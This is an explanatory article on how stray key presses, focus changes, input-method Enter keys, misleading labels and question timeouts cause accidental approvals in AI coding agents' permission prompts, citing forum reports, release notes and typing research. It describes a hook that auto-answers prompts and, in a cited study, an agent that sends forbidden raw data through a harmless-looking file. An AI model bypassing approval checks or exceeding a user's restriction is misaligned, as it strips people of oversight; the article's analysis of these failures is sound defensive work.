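# Accidental approvals: how stray key presses, focus changes and habit can approve an AI agent's actions

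## What is a permission prompt, and what counts as an accidental approval?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The actions may be commands on a person's own computer, edits to files, or clicks and typing in a browser. Because the model sometimes chooses badly, most agent tools stop before certain actions and ask the person to allow or deny them. This request is called a permission prompt. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found such prompts in 15 of the 21 production systems they examined. They also write that one request to a coding agent, such as restructuring a program's login module, can bring up dozens of prompts, though they offer that number as an illustration and not as a measurement.

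An accidental approval is one that the tool records and acts on although the person did not decide to give it. For example, someone may press Enter to finish a line of text just after a prompt has opened in the same window, and the keypress approves the command. A person may also mistake the prompt for a different question, or press the usual key before reading it.

### One step of an agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs in a terminal, a text window for typing commands. Suppose a programmer asks it to fix a bug in a web application. The model edits a file and then proposes to run `npm test`, the usual command for testing a JavaScript project. A language model produces only text, so the command hasn't run yet. The program around the model first checks the proposal against a list of rules.

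According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks first for rules that deny a command, then for rules that require asking the user, then for rules that allow it, and applies the first one that matches. A rule denying all `aws` commands therefore overrides a rule allowing a particular `aws` command. Some read-only commands, such as `ls`, which lists files, run without a prompt. `npm test` is not one of them, so if no rule covers it, Claude Code in Manual mode opens a permission prompt. The prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command, and a question asking whether to proceed. The user can choose from four answers listed below the question: yes; yes, and don't ask again for `npm test *`; yes, and switch to auto mode, in which an automatic classifier reviews actions instead of the user; and no.

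The command waits until the person presses a key, which the program maps to one of the four answers. If the answer is yes, the program starts the command and passes the output to the model, which proposes the next action, and the loop begins again. There is no second prompt about a command that has just started.

Some tools have a second safeguard besides the prompt. The documentation for OpenAI's *Codex*, another coding agent, describes a sandbox and an approval policy. The sandbox uses the operating system to confine the agent, typically to the project folder and without network access, and the policy sets when the agent must stop and ask. A sandbox limits the damage from an accidental approval, but not always. For example, OpenOxide's *Approval Flow*, a technical reference that traces approvals through the source code of several agents, describes a Codex prompt that appears when the sandbox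 detects a command trying to reach the network, and approving that prompt lets the command through.

### Answers, keys and what they cover

Nearly every tool lets users approve either a single action or that action and a class of later ones. The table lists the answers and keys that Anthropic documents for Claude Code, and those that OpenOxide found in the code of Codex and two open-source coding agents, OpenCode and Aider.

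| Tool | Allow once | Allow more than this action | Deny | Enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | "Yes" | "Yes, and don't ask again" | "No", or Esc | confirms |
| Codex | Y | P (commands with the same beginning); A (these files, or this network host, for the session) | N or Esc | confirms the highlighted option |
| OpenCode | "Allow once" | "Allow always", then a second confirmation | "Reject", or Esc | selects the current option |
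| Aider | Y | A (the rest of a batch; not for shell commands) | N | takes the default, usually yes |

The last column concerns the default option, which is already selected when a prompt opens and which Enter confirms. Aider prints it in brackets at the end of the question: `(Y)es/(N)o [Yes]:`. Its developers did treat shell commands as riskier than other actions in the `--yes-always` setting, which answers no to questions about them and yes to all others. OpenOxide lists no such exception for a person who presses Enter. In Codex and OpenCode, Enter confirms whichever option the cursor is on, and an approving answer comes first in both lists.

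Single letters can approve an action too, even when the prompt doesn't show them. In a note preserved in *Agent IDE*, a separately developed copy of Codex, Raduan A. explained that Y and A already worked as answers in Codex but the prompt did not display them. The change Raduan A. contributed in November 2025 put the letters next to the options. For Claude Code, a key table that Anthropic published in mid-2026 lists both Y and Enter for the action "confirm". Version 2.1.280 dropped Y as a default, but Anthropic notes that Y still works for anyone who created a key settings file with the tool's own command before that version, if the file still lists it.

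Keyboard focus determines whether a Y counts as a letter or as an answer. The part of the screen that has the focus receives what the person types. In Claude Code, a Y typed into a text field with focus is a letter, even if the person has assigned Y to "confirm", but Enter, Escape and Tab keep their command functions there. The focus usually moves when a permission prompt opens. OpenCode blocks its message box while a prompt is pending, and Codex lays the prompt over the pane at the bottom of the window. A key press meant for the message can then answer the prompt instead. Interface designers call it focus stealing when a window or prompt takes the focus without the person asking for it.

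The harm a wrong key press can do depends largely on whether it grants a standing permission, which also covers later actions. Choosing "Don't ask again" for a shell command in Claude Code writes a rule into a settings file, and the rule applies to future sessions anywhere in the same code repository. In a rule such as `npm test *`, the asterisk stands for any text, so the rule allows the command with whatever arguments the model adds. If a line chains several commands, one answer can save up to five rules. Permission to edit files is narrower and ends with the session. In OpenCode, "Allow always" lasts until a restart. It also approves any waiting requests from the same session that the new rule covers, so a single answer can approve actions whose prompts the person never reached.

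Claude Code offers the longer-lasting answers only when the prompt can show everything they would allow. Wang and colleagues nevertheless object that "always allow" answers widen an agent's reach step by step, with no principled mechanism to narrow it again. A Claude Code user can delete a rule by hand from the list under `/permissions`, but someone who approved it by accident may well not know it exists.

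### Slips, mistakes and three kinds of accident

In *Errors in Human Performance*, the psychologist Donald Norman (1980) distinguished mistakes, which are errors in forming an intention, from slips, which are errors in carrying one out. Someone who means to deny a command but presses the key for yes has made a slip.

A person might read a command that deletes a folder called `build`, approve it because they believe the folder holds only files the computer can regenerate, and lose the only copy of something. This is a mistake in Norman's sense, not an accidental approval, because the person decided to say yes and the tool recorded that decision correctly. The two need different remedies. Better information about the folder might have prevented this mistake, but a different key for yes would not have. A separate failure occurs when a prompt shows false content, so that even a careful reader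 approves something other than what the screen describes.

*Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) examined roughly 1,000 incidents, about 200 of them from Norman's own collection. One of its categories, the mode error, applies directly to permission prompts. A mode error occurs when a person misjudges which state a device is in and does what would have been right in another state. The name comes from text editors that had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, a person who typed the word "edit" as text while the program was in command mode lost the whole manuscript and the ability to undo the damage. Computers accounted for more of the mode errors in the collection than any other source.

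A capture error occurs when a familiar habit replaces the action a person intended. Norman writes, "Pass too near a well-formed habit and it will capture your behavior." His classic example, from William James, is of absent-minded people who go to the bedroom to change for dinner, take off one garment after another, and end up in bed.

The line between slips and mistakes is less clear than Norman's definitions suggest. In the 1980 report, mistakes arise when a person misclassifies the situation. The 1981 paper describes mode errors the same way and lists them under the formation of the intention, yet counts them as slips because the person's purpose and its execution were both sound and only the reading of the situation was wrong. Norman's 1983 article, *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, avoids this problem by defining a slip by its outcome, as a result that does not match a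 proper intention. This definition is more useful for permission prompts because it does not require that the person was careless.

That matters most for in-flight input, meaning key presses or clicks that a person begins for one target but that arrive after another has replaced it. For example, a programmer finishing a message to the agent moves a finger toward Enter, and the prompt opens before the key goes down. This is a slip by the 1983 definition, but it would be a stretch to call it a mode error, since no prompt was open when the movement began and the programmer's picture of the screen was correct.

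A person misreads a prompt when they look at the question and mean to answer it, but misunderstand what the question or the key means. Mode errors belong in this category. In Claude Code before version 2.1.235, for example, pressing Shift+Tab inside the comment field of a file prompt approved the action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment. In later versions, the same keys only close the field. Labels can also mislead. "Don't ask again" stores a refusal in Aider but an approval in Claude Code, where the label begins with "Yes". A misreading can also make an approval broader than the person intended. Someone who means to allow one command but grants a standing permission has decided only on that command, so the rest of the approval is accidental.

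Approving a permission prompt by reflex is a capture error, in which habit takes over from a deliberate choice. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) gives an example from office work: a person closes a document after an hour of editing, a dialog asks whether to close without saving, and the person clicks Yes without thinking. The prompt was visible, the question was clear, and the button worked as labeled, but the person never made a decision. Habituation, the weakening of attention to a prompt through repetition, makes this more likely.

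Reflexive approvals are also the hardest kind to distinguish from deliberate ones. An observer would see the same quick key press from someone who decided at the start of a session to approve everything unread and from someone whose finger moved before they had decided anything. Only the second person's approvals are accidental, although the first person's decision may have been foolish. The three kinds of accident can also overlap. Norman remarks that most slips have several causes, and a person who habitually presses Enter at once is presumably also more likely to be already pressing it when a prompt opens.

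### The same record for a decision and a stray key

None of these differences reaches the tool. In the Codex code that OpenOxide describes, Y and an Enter on "Yes, proceed" both produce the value `Approved`, and the program adds a line to the transcript that begins "You approved codex to run". OpenCode sends its server one of three words, "once", "always" or "reject", with an optional message. Neither format includes how long the prompt had been visible or whether the person was typing when it opened, so the log entry for a deliberate approval is the same as the one for a stray Enter.

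The transcript line still has some value. Norman argued that people can detect a slip only if something reveals the difference between what they intended and what happened. A visible "You approved" can do that, though only after the command has begun. On most prompts, Claude Code also lets a person press Tab and attach a comment to a yes. A written comment is fair evidence that the person was making a decision, but comments are optional, and pressing Enter on an empty comment field submits the answer without one.

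The gap in the record weakens an argument for having prompts at all. Wang and colleagues hold that human approval is a more reliable guide to what a user wants than a second language model's guess, because a person who approves an action expresses an intention directly, so nobody has to infer it. This is persuasive only if the person decided to approve the action, since otherwise the tool is still inferring an intention from a single key press. They concede that users under a stream of prompts become "OK-button machines", and treat this as a problem of cognitive burden. But in-flight input can defeat the check without any such burden, even on the first prompt of the day, when the user is fully attentive.

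## How does a key press meant for something else reach the prompt?

An agent may work for several minutes on one request, and some people use the time to write the next one. In the support forum thread *Text cursor constantly dragged into the open windows*, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, describes routinely doing this in the same chat or in a second chat about another part of the system. The agent can propose an action while the person is still typing, so a permission prompt can open between any two key presses, and the next key may land on it.

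### When Enter changes its meaning

In *1.5.5 Popup grabbing &lt;enter&gt; key again wiping out code*, a user of Cursor 1.5.5, built in August 2025, describes losing work this way. The user was typing a message while the agent was busy. Just before the user pressed Enter to send it, a pop-up opened with a request to check out files, and the key press approved the request. Checking out a file in Git, a version control system, can replace the copy someone is working on with an older stored one, and the user had to recreate the file.

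The keyboard signals a key press to the operating system, which passes it to the active window. The program in that window then sends it to whichever element has keyboard focus when the program handles the key. The focus may have moved since the person decided to press the key. If a prompt has taken the focus in the meantime, pressing Enter to send a message confirms the prompt's default option instead.

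Each of these steps is normal for a program with more than one input field. The problem is that Enter has two meanings in the same panel, which switches between them regardless of what the person is doing. A user in another Cursor thread, *Agent pop-up conflicts with chat window input UX agonizing pain*, identifies much the same problem and suggests that a prompt that would interrupt someone's typing should wait until they have sent their message.

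People can approve an action by accident even when they aren't writing to the agent. In *ENTER for search interface conflicts with ENTER for agent approval dialog*, a user of the later Cursor 3.2.0 was searching the chat and pressing Enter, presumably to move from one match to the next. An approval dialog opened, and one of those presses approved the request. The user wrote, "Hopefully this approve did not harm me", which suggests they did not know what they had approved.

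Moving the focus somewhere other than the prompt creates a different problem. In Cursor 1.5.9, built five days after the version that approved the checkout, a permission prompt disabled the chat box and moved the focus to whatever file was open in the editor. According to a user in *Enter key short cut not working on macOS to run terminal command*, anyone writing a message at that moment ended up typing into their code. Users of version 1.5.11 saw the same behavior. These key presses don't approve anything, but they can break the program being edited.

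Similar but milder faults have appeared since. In *Text input cursor misbehavior*, a user of Cursor 1.7.23 reports that the text cursor kept jumping to the end of the message box while an approval was pending, so they could insert only one character at a time in the middle of a sentence. In *Prompt text clears when a permission dialog appears*, ElAmir_Mansour reports that a half-written message disappeared when a permission dialog opened in Google's coding tool Antigravity. A member of the forum's support staff tried to reproduce this but could not.

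### Keys that wait in a buffer

In a terminal, a key press can reach the prompt even if the person pressed the key well before the prompt appeared. The terminal turns each press into a character or a short code, and the operating system holds these in an input buffer until the program reads them. A busy program may leave several key presses unread. If it then opens a permission prompt and resumes reading, it takes the oldest one first and may treat it as the answer to the prompt.

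For example, someone might type a short reply and press Enter while the screen is frozen, then press Enter again when nothing happens. When the program catches up, it sends the message on the first Enter and opens a prompt for the agent's next command. If the second Enter is still in the buffer, it confirms the default option before the person has seen the prompt, so paying more attention or reacting faster would not have helped.

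A program can empty the buffer when it opens a prompt, which removes the keys already waiting but not any that arrive just after. Some tools therefore also add a grace period, during which they ignore key presses. A change to the terminal agent Crush, *fix(permissions): ignore all keys briefly after dialog opens*, adds one.

Working on a remote computer lengthens the time in which a key press can reach a prompt by accident. Suppose a signal takes 50 milliseconds (ms) to travel each way. The prompt can then receive keys pressed up to 50 ms before it opened, and the person does not see it until 50 ms after it opened. The delay therefore adds 100 ms to the time in which an accident can happen. Emptying the buffer on the remote computer does not remove keys that are still in transit.

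### Held keys, double clicks and pasted text

When someone holds a key down, the computer repeats it until they let go. The repeats go to whichever element has the focus, so a key pressed in one place can keep acting in another. People hold Backspace more than most keys because doing so quickly deletes several words.

In the Cursor thread *Composer hijacks focus (backspaces are evil)*, a user reports that when Composer, Cursor's agent for editing code, finished a reply, focus jumped from the terminal, or wherever else they were typing, to its list of proposed changes. The user was pressing Backspace at the time, and each press erased a whole block of code instead of a letter. Undo could restore the blocks, but the user did not know how many had gone, and so did not know when to stop. The user does not say whether they were holding the key or tapping it. This was not an accidental approval,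 since there was no permission prompt, but the key presses reached the wrong target in the same way.

Holding down Enter repeats the key press, which could approve more than one prompt if a second opened as soon as the first closed. Graphical programs can usually tell a repeat from a fresh press and ignore it. Many terminals pass on only the characters, so a program running in them cannot tell a held key from a series of quick presses.

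Mouse clicks can also approve a prompt by accident. If a prompt opens under the pointer after the first click of a double-click on a file name, the second click can land on its "Allow" button. The same can happen with two prompts in a row if their buttons appear in the same place. Web browsers had to deal with this problem long before agents existed. It can now affect terminal users too, because Anthropic has added mouse clicks to Claude Code's permission prompts in fullscreen mode. A setting turns clicks off there but keeps the scroll wheel working.

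Pasting text into a terminal can answer a prompt by accident. When someone pastes several lines, the line breaks may reach the program as the same character that the Enter key produces. If a prompt has the focus, the first line break can confirm its default option, and a letter or digit earlier in the paste may already have chosen an answer. Modern terminals can mark the beginning and end of a paste so that the program can tell it from typing, but this protects a prompt only if the program turns this feature on and the prompt ignores the pasted text.

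### How many keys arrive before the person can stop?

A person who sees a prompt open while typing can't stop immediately. The number of key presses that reach the prompt before they stop depends on how fast they type and how long they take to react.

In *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018) recorded 168,960 volunteers, who each copied 15 English sentences as quickly and accurately as possible. The average time between key presses was 238.66 ms. It was about 122 ms among the fastest tenth, who typed more than about 78 words per minute, and about 481 ms among the slowest tenth.

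*Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of 1,469 adults in New Zealand, who pressed a button as soon as a black-and-white bull's eye appeared on a screen. They took 231 ms on average, or 213 ms after subtracting the delays of the screen and the mouse. The lower figure is the better measure of the nervous system's speed. For a permission prompt, the 231 ms figure is more suitable because an agent tool also has delays, during which keys can reach the prompt.

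Suppose that a person types at the average speed, one key every 239 ms, and the prompt opens 100 ms after a key press. The next key goes down 139 ms after the prompt opens. The person needs 231 ms to react to the prompt, so this key lands on it. The following key would come at 378 ms, and by then the person has stopped typing. If the keys are evenly spaced, the person avoids sending a key to the prompt only when it opens within about 8 ms after a key press. A prompt that opens at a random moment therefore receives one key about 97 times in 100.

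More generally, the average number of key presses that land on the prompt is the reaction time divided by the time between presses. The table gives this number for three typing speeds. Its last column uses a reaction time of 400 ms, because Woods and colleagues list other large studies with averages from 233 ms to nearly 400 ms.

| Typist | Gap between keys | Keys landing in 231 ms | Keys landing in 400 ms |
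|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest tenth | 481 ms | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average | 239 ms | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Fastest tenth | 122 ms | 1.9 | 3.3 |

Fast typists are more exposed because they press more keys in the same time. They are also more likely to press a key before releasing the previous one. Dhakal and colleagues found that people did this for 25 percent of keys, and the fastest tenth did so for about half. A fast typist may well already be pressing the next key when a prompt opens.

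These results are probably too low. Participants in the reaction test only had to wait, with a finger already on the button, for a signal they knew would come within a second or two. Someone writing to an agent is thinking about the message and may be looking at the keyboard. But people pause more when composing a message than when copying one, so a prompt will sometimes open when the user isn't about to press a key. The typing figures also come from visitors to a typing-test website, most of whom were young and 72 percent of whom had some typing training.

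Another, more basic objection is that pressing a button in response to a signal differs from stopping one's own typing. Psychologists describe stopping as a race. Teichert and Ferrera (2015), in *A new paradigm and computational framework to estimate stop-signal reaction time distributions*, explain that each planned key press is a "go" process and that a signal to stop starts a competing "stop" process. If the go process finishes first, the finger presses the key despite the signal. They asked six people to press keys as fast as they could until they heard a tone, and estimated that stopping took about as long as starting, or slightly less. The sample was small and included an author, but the result makes reaction time a reasonable stand-in for stopping time.

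Earlier experiments counted the keys directly. *A Quantitative Model of Expert Transcription Typing* (John, 1993) reports a 1982 study in which the psychologist Gordon Logan asked skilled typists to stop as soon as they heard a tone. On average, they typed another 1.57 characters in the first test, 1.41 in the second and 2.16 in the third, when they were typing whole sentences. Teichert and Ferrera put the gap between keys for these typists at about 200 ms. Dividing 231 ms by 200 ms predicts only about 1.2 characters, so this calculation underestimates the number, even for people listening for the signal.

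A tone is easier to notice than a change on a screen. In two other studies that John describes, typists copied text in which a letter sometimes changed as they typed, and they had to type the new letter. To succeed half the time, they needed the change to appear about three characters ahead of the one they were typing. Replacing a letter is harder than stopping, so three characters is not a direct estimate for permission prompts. Still, the signal was visual, like a prompt, and these typists knew that changes would occur.

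Logan's typists could stop in the middle of a word, but when the tone came just before "the", they tended to finish the word and type the space after it. Logan thought they typed such a common word as a single unit. John suggests instead that the letters of "the" and the space alternate between hands, so the brain can start the later presses before the earlier ones are complete. Under either explanation, a prompt that opened just before "the" could receive four key presses, the last of them a space.

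Whether a stray key press does harm depends on the key, and most letters do nothing in most prompts. If words average five letters, as John assumes, every sixth key press is a space. If Space means yes, a stray press would then approve about 16 of every 100 prompts that open while an average typist is in mid-sentence. If only Enter approves and the message is 60 characters long, it would approve between one and two of every 100. People who type Japanese or Chinese through an input method editor press Enter more often, because it also confirms words. These figures are illustrations based on the averages above, and nobody has measured the actual rates in an agent tool.

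### What users' reports can establish

The calculation does not depend on any particular product, so the same failure should appear wherever a new prompt takes the focus and accepts an ordinary key. The Cursor threads provide evidence of this for one product. Besides the user who lost files to a checkout, another user replied in *Agent pop-up conflicts with chat window input UX agonizing pain* that they had unintentionally run a command "several times" and called the focus stealing dangerous.

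SynapseAI's *VS Code*, an entry in a database of fixes for coding agents, gives a second-hand account of a similar problem in Claude Code, summarizing issue 37955 from its public list of problems. In the extension that runs Claude Code inside VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, a permission prompt that opened while the user was typing took the keyboard focus, and Enter, Space, 1 or 2 could then approve the action. Space and the digits increase the risk because people type them in the middle of sentences. If the extension lists its answers in the same order as the terminal version, a stray 2 would also grant a standing permission. The entry gives no version number and describes no specific command approved this way, so it is weaker evidence than the account of the lost files.

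The remedy that SynapseAI recommends is worse than the problem for many users. It is a hook, a small script that Claude Code runs when it is about to ask for permission. The script answers the request before the prompt can open. It allows all edits, reads and searches. It denies shell commands that contain `rm -rf`, which deletes folders, or `git push --force`, which can overwrite shared work, and allows all other commands. Stray keys can't approve anything because no prompt opens, but the user also loses the chance to refuse, so a checkout like the one that wiped out the Cursor user's files would go through.

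The reports also indicate that a fix may not last. The user who lost files in *1.5.5 Popup grabbing &lt;enter&gt; key again wiping out code* wrote that Cursor had fixed the bug for a while before it came back. A staff member asked for a video but did not confirm this history. The evidence is firmer in the later thread about the search box, where staff called the fault "the same class of keybinding conflict" as one the user had reported before, and said the team was tracking it. Different code may have been responsible each time. Any new dialog that accepts Enter can bring the problem back, even if the old one still works as intended.

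Part of the reason may be that some users want the behavior that others complain about. In *Enter key does not approve shell commands in Agents Window (Glass UI)*, a user reports as a bug that Enter does nothing in Cursor's newer Agents Window, where only a click approves a command. The user likes that Enter still works in the editor window when the prompt has the focus. Approving with Enter is convenient for someone who is waiting for the prompt and has read it.

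The threads can't show how often stray keys reach prompts, because nobody knows how many prompts opened in the same period while people were typing, or how many of those received a key. The threads may undercount these cases, since people who lose a file are more likely to post than people whose stray Enter approved a harmless test, and people who never noticed the approval can't report it. They may also overcount them, since one user may post several times about a single fault, and a few loud complaints can make a rare event look common.

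A tool's developers could better estimate the number of accidental approvals by recording how long each prompt had been open when it was answered. Woods and colleagues discarded any response that came less than 110 ms after the signal because it was too early to be a reaction. By the same standard, a yes entered less than 110 ms after a permission prompt appears cannot be a response to what the prompt shows. Counting these answers would give a rough guide at best, because some would come from people who expected the prompt and pressed Enter early on purpose, and many accidental approvals would come later.

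## Which prompts mislead a person who is looking at them?

A person can watch a prompt open, stop typing, read it and still approve something by accident. This happens when a key, a button or text in the prompt does not mean what it appears to.

### Shift+Tab in a comment field

In most forms, Tab moves forward and Shift+Tab moves back, so someone who opens the comment field of a Claude Code prompt and then decides not to comment might well press Shift+Tab to leave it. Until August 2026, pressing Shift+Tab there approved the edit and all others in the session, so no later edit prompt would appear to alert the person.

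The keys were evidently also a shortcut for allowing all edits, and the shortcut stayed active while the person typed in a field that looked like any other text field.

Anthropic fixed the fault in version 2.1.235, which came out on August 18, 2026. Ishikawa (2026) tested the new behavior the next day in *Claude Code v2.1.235 Major Updates*. Ishikawa asked Claude Code to change "hello" in a file to "hello world", moved to "No" when the prompt opened, pressed Tab and typed a comment. Shift+Tab now closed the comment field without approving the edit. Ishikawa used the footer badge for Manual mode to check that the session had gained no wider permission.

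Ishikawa did not run the old version, so the test confirms the fix but not the original fault. The fault would matter most for comments on "No", which people use to tell the agent what to do instead. If it occurred there too, someone could have approved an edit while explaining why they were refusing it.

The same release fixed a lag in Claude Code's menus. If a person pressed an arrow key and then quickly pressed Enter, the program confirmed the option that had been highlighted before the arrow key was pressed. Ishikawa's summary refers to dialogs in general. If permission prompts were among them, a person who moved down to "No" and quickly pressed Enter could have approved the action, because every option above "No" approves it.

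A wrong label can have a similar effect. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a fix to the card that shows a plan in Claude Code's VS Code extension. The card's hint read "Esc to cancel", but pressing Escape sent the person's comments to the agent.

### Enter while choosing a word

People who type Chinese usually enter the sound of a word, and the input method editor (IME) offers characters that match it. Many characters sound the same, so choosing from the list is a routine part of typing. The text is provisional until the person picks a character, a stage programmers call composition. Pressing Enter often confirms the highlighted character and ends composition.

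The forum thread *Agent's run command conflict with Traditional Chinese confirm word* describes a permission prompt in Cursor 1.3.9 (built in August 2025) that offered to run or skip a command. When the user pressed Enter to confirm a Chinese character, the same key press also ran the command. The up and down arrows, which move through the list of characters, had the same problem. The user suggested copying Google's search box, where the first Enter confirms the word and the second starts the search.

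Cursor is built on browser technology, and browsers supply the information needed for this. Each key event has a property called `isComposing`, which is true while a word is unfinished. A program that treats Enter as "submit" should check that property first:

`if (event.key === 'Enter' && !event.isComposing) { submitForm(); }`

In *[Critical i18n] IME Enter key triggers unintended submission in Chat and AskQuestion* (2026), a user attributes a related fault to the lack of this check. When the user pressed Enter to confirm a Japanese word in the form where Cursor's agent asks questions, every answer on the form was submitted, finished or not, and could not be taken back. The agent acts on the answers it receives, although submitting them did not directly approve a command.

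Cursor's developers had already solved the problem in the main chat box, which handled composition correctly. A staff member agreed that the fix was trivial and found an earlier, similar report from April 2024. The forum closed the thread automatically before anyone announced a fix.

The fault can also depend on the operating system. Unity, which makes a game engine, recorded that Enter sent unfinished Japanese messages to its AI assistant on macOS, but could not reproduce this on Windows 11. A team that tests on only one system could miss the fault.

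Claude Code's VS Code extension makes the permission prompt wait up to 20 seconds if the user is partway through typing a Japanese or Chinese word. According to Releasebot, version 2.1.335, from early December 2026, made these prompts accept keys again after the wait, which suggests that some had stayed unresponsive to the keyboard.

Without the time limit, an abandoned, half-typed word could prevent someone from answering the prompt by keyboard at all. But a person who stops mid-word to read a long prompt may press Enter after 20 seconds to confirm the word and accidentally approve the action. Also checking `isComposing` would prevent this, because that check depends on whether the word is finished, not on how long it has taken.

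### Rows and buttons that do more than they show

A coding agent can hand part of a job to a second agent, called a subagent. In Cursor's Agents Window, a subagent that needs approval appears as a row with a yellow dot, its name, a short form of the command and a blue "Allow" button. In *Allow button on subagents misbehaving*, a user of version 3.3.30, from May 2026, reports that clicking anywhere in the row allowed the command. The user had wanted to open the subagent to see what it was about to run.

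A staff member, however, said that the whole row works as an "Open" button, so clicking the name or the dot opens the subagent's own view, where the request is still waiting for an answer. To the user, it can look as if clicking anywhere on the row means "Allow". Cursor's pre-release version already had improvements.

The user replied that the click opened the view and also started the command before they could read it in full. Staff said this would be a separate and more serious fault. They asked for a recording, and whether the user had turned on a setting that runs commands without approval. That setting would explain both accounts, since the command would have started regardless of what the user clicked, but the thread does not establish the cause.

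Even if staff were right, the row had a design problem. It showed only fragments such as `pwd` or `docker-compose`, so a careful person who wanted to learn more had to click on it, right beside the approval button.

In *‘Allow’ Button Requires Multiple Clicks*, Nikolay_Kolev reports the opposite problem in version 3.6.31, where the subagent sometimes went ahead only after several clicks on "Allow". Nikolay_Kolev guessed that Cursor had put several requests behind one button and that each click answered one. Staff confirmed that the number of clicks needed was unclear, but did not confirm the reason. They advised opening the subagent to see what it was asking for.

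If the guess is right, the later clicks are accidental approvals. A person who presses a button and sees no result assumes the click failed and presses again, without knowing that the second click answers a new request. Buttons that do fail encourage this. For example, Releasebot lists a fault in Claude Code's VS Code extension where clicking "Yes" on a permission prompt had no effect in some cases.

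A click can also count as an answer when the person only meant to bring the window to the front. In a Hacker News discussion with Thariq, an engineer on the Claude Code team, several users describe clicking on the terminal for this reason. One says that Claude Code took such clicks as approval although they landed "nowhere near the question being asked". These anecdotes are unverified, but they are consistent with the mouse support that Anthropic added to fullscreen mode. Many terminal users don't expect a click to choose anything.

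### Questions that continued without an answer

Claude Code can use a tool called AskUserQuestion to ask the person a multiple-choice question, such as which database to use. For a time in mid-2026, the agent carried on without an answer if nobody responded within a time limit. *make claude code wait for your answer again* complains that its writer has spent longer than that choosing lunch.

Thariq, who built the tool and added the timer, explained that users had found long jobs held up by unexpected questions. One user in the discussion had left a job to run for hours and returned to find that it had stopped at a question near the start. Thariq apologized for how the timer was introduced, and wrote that it should have been optional and included in the list of changes.

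The harm an unanswered question could do depended on what the agent was already allowed to do. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* distinguishes requests for permission to use a tool from clarifying questions, so a clarifying question that timed out did not answer a permission prompt. A command that needed permission should still have opened a permission prompt.

That protection disappears if the agent already has permission for the action. Suppose it asks whether to keep or delete some old test data, and the person has earlier granted standing permission for the delete command. The agent could then take the lack of an answer as a decision and delete the data without another prompt. Thariq had not designed the questions as a safety check, but acknowledged that some users had come to rely on them as one.

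Claude Code version 2.1.200, released on July 3, 2026, turned the timer off by default. People who want it can choose a limit of 60 seconds, 5 minutes or 10 minutes. When the time runs out, Claude Code takes whichever option is selected, or none if the person has selected nothing (Ishikawa, 2026, *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates*). It does not default to the option that the model marked as recommended.

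Under this rule, someone may select an answer provisionally, go to check a detail and come back to find it submitted. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, advises a longer limit, or none, for work that involves important decisions. Claude Code reads the setting only from a person's own settings file, so a shared project can't turn the timer on for everyone who opens it.

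Anthropic (2026) later added a setting, `permissions.denyInsteadOfPrompting`, that makes Claude Code deny any action that would otherwise require a permission prompt and continue with the rest of its work. This keeps long jobs running without counting silence as consent, although a job may fail if it needed the denied action.

Cursor had a similar problem for a different reason. DevinBaillie (2026), in *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, found that the agent sometimes received a message that the user had skipped its questions when the user had done nothing. The message arrived after 18 minutes to more than three hours in eight timed tests, and after about 44 seconds in an earlier overnight session. At least once, it arrived while DevinBaillie was typing an answer. The agent could not distinguish it from a real skip because the messages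 were identical.

Staff traced the fault to connections that dropped after a long idle period. When this happened, the unanswered question returned an empty result, which Cursor treated as a skip. The prompts for terminal commands and edits had a safeguard against dropped connections that the question form lacked. As in Claude Code, leaving a question unanswered did not approve a command, but it could still influence what an agent that had permission to act did next. Another user in the thread describes returning to a computer to find the questions still on the screen and the files already changed.

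The form could also still look usable after it had stopped working. In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a user of version 3.7.40 left one question untouched, typed part of an answer to a second and selected an option for a third without confirming it. All three questions timed out, but the form stayed open each time. Staff had thought this version already included the fix. They later told DevinBaillie that from version 3.10 the agent keeps waiting for a reply.

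### Text that hides the action or its scope

A prompt can also leave out what the person needs to know, even if its keys and buttons work. Before version 2.1.235, the "don't ask again" text in Claude Code did not always match the permission being granted. Ishikawa gives no example of a mismatch, so it is unclear how much the two could differ. Since that version, the text has matched the actual scope of the permission, and the option has appeared only when the prompt can show the full scope.

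The same release changed the prompts for notebooks, documents that divide code into blocks called cells. When Claude Code could not read a notebook or a cell, the prompt to delete or replace that cell left out its existing content without mentioning the omission. A person could have concluded that the cell was empty. The prompt now gives the reason the content is missing.

A simpler problem is that long text does not fit on the screen. According to an unofficial copy of the *Claude Code Changelog*, Anthropic made dialogs taller than the terminal scrollable with the keyboard and the mouse wheel. Scrolling helps only if the person realizes there is more to read. Releasebot lists later faults of this kind in version 2.1.333, from about December 1, 2026. Lines went missing above a tall permission prompt on Windows, and in VS Code long questions opened with their first lines scrolled out of view.

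One fault in that list is more serious. VS Code can show a proposed edit in a separate tab, where the person may correct it before approving. If the editor took between 10 and 30 seconds to respond, pressing "Yes" dropped the corrections, so the tool recorded approval of a different version from the one the person had deliberately approved.

The strictest rule so far applies to "Recently blocked", a list in Claude Code where a person can approve calls that the program stopped earlier. According to Anthropic, since October 30, 2026, Claude Code has refused approval there for any call that the person cannot read in full. If the terminal window is too short to show the whole call, the person has to enlarge the window first. This small extra step is worthwhile for a long shell command, because the most important part may come at the end.

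### Do people decide better when a prompt shows the consequences?

A person may read the full text of a command and still not know what it would lead to. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests prompts that state the consequence. In its main example, a person asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv` and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so only the file's history reveals the problem.

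The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Every participant judged 12 requests, six of which broke a restriction the user had set. The first interface showed a short description of the action, and the second added the exact details of the call. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect directly above the buttons. It did not label any request as a violation.

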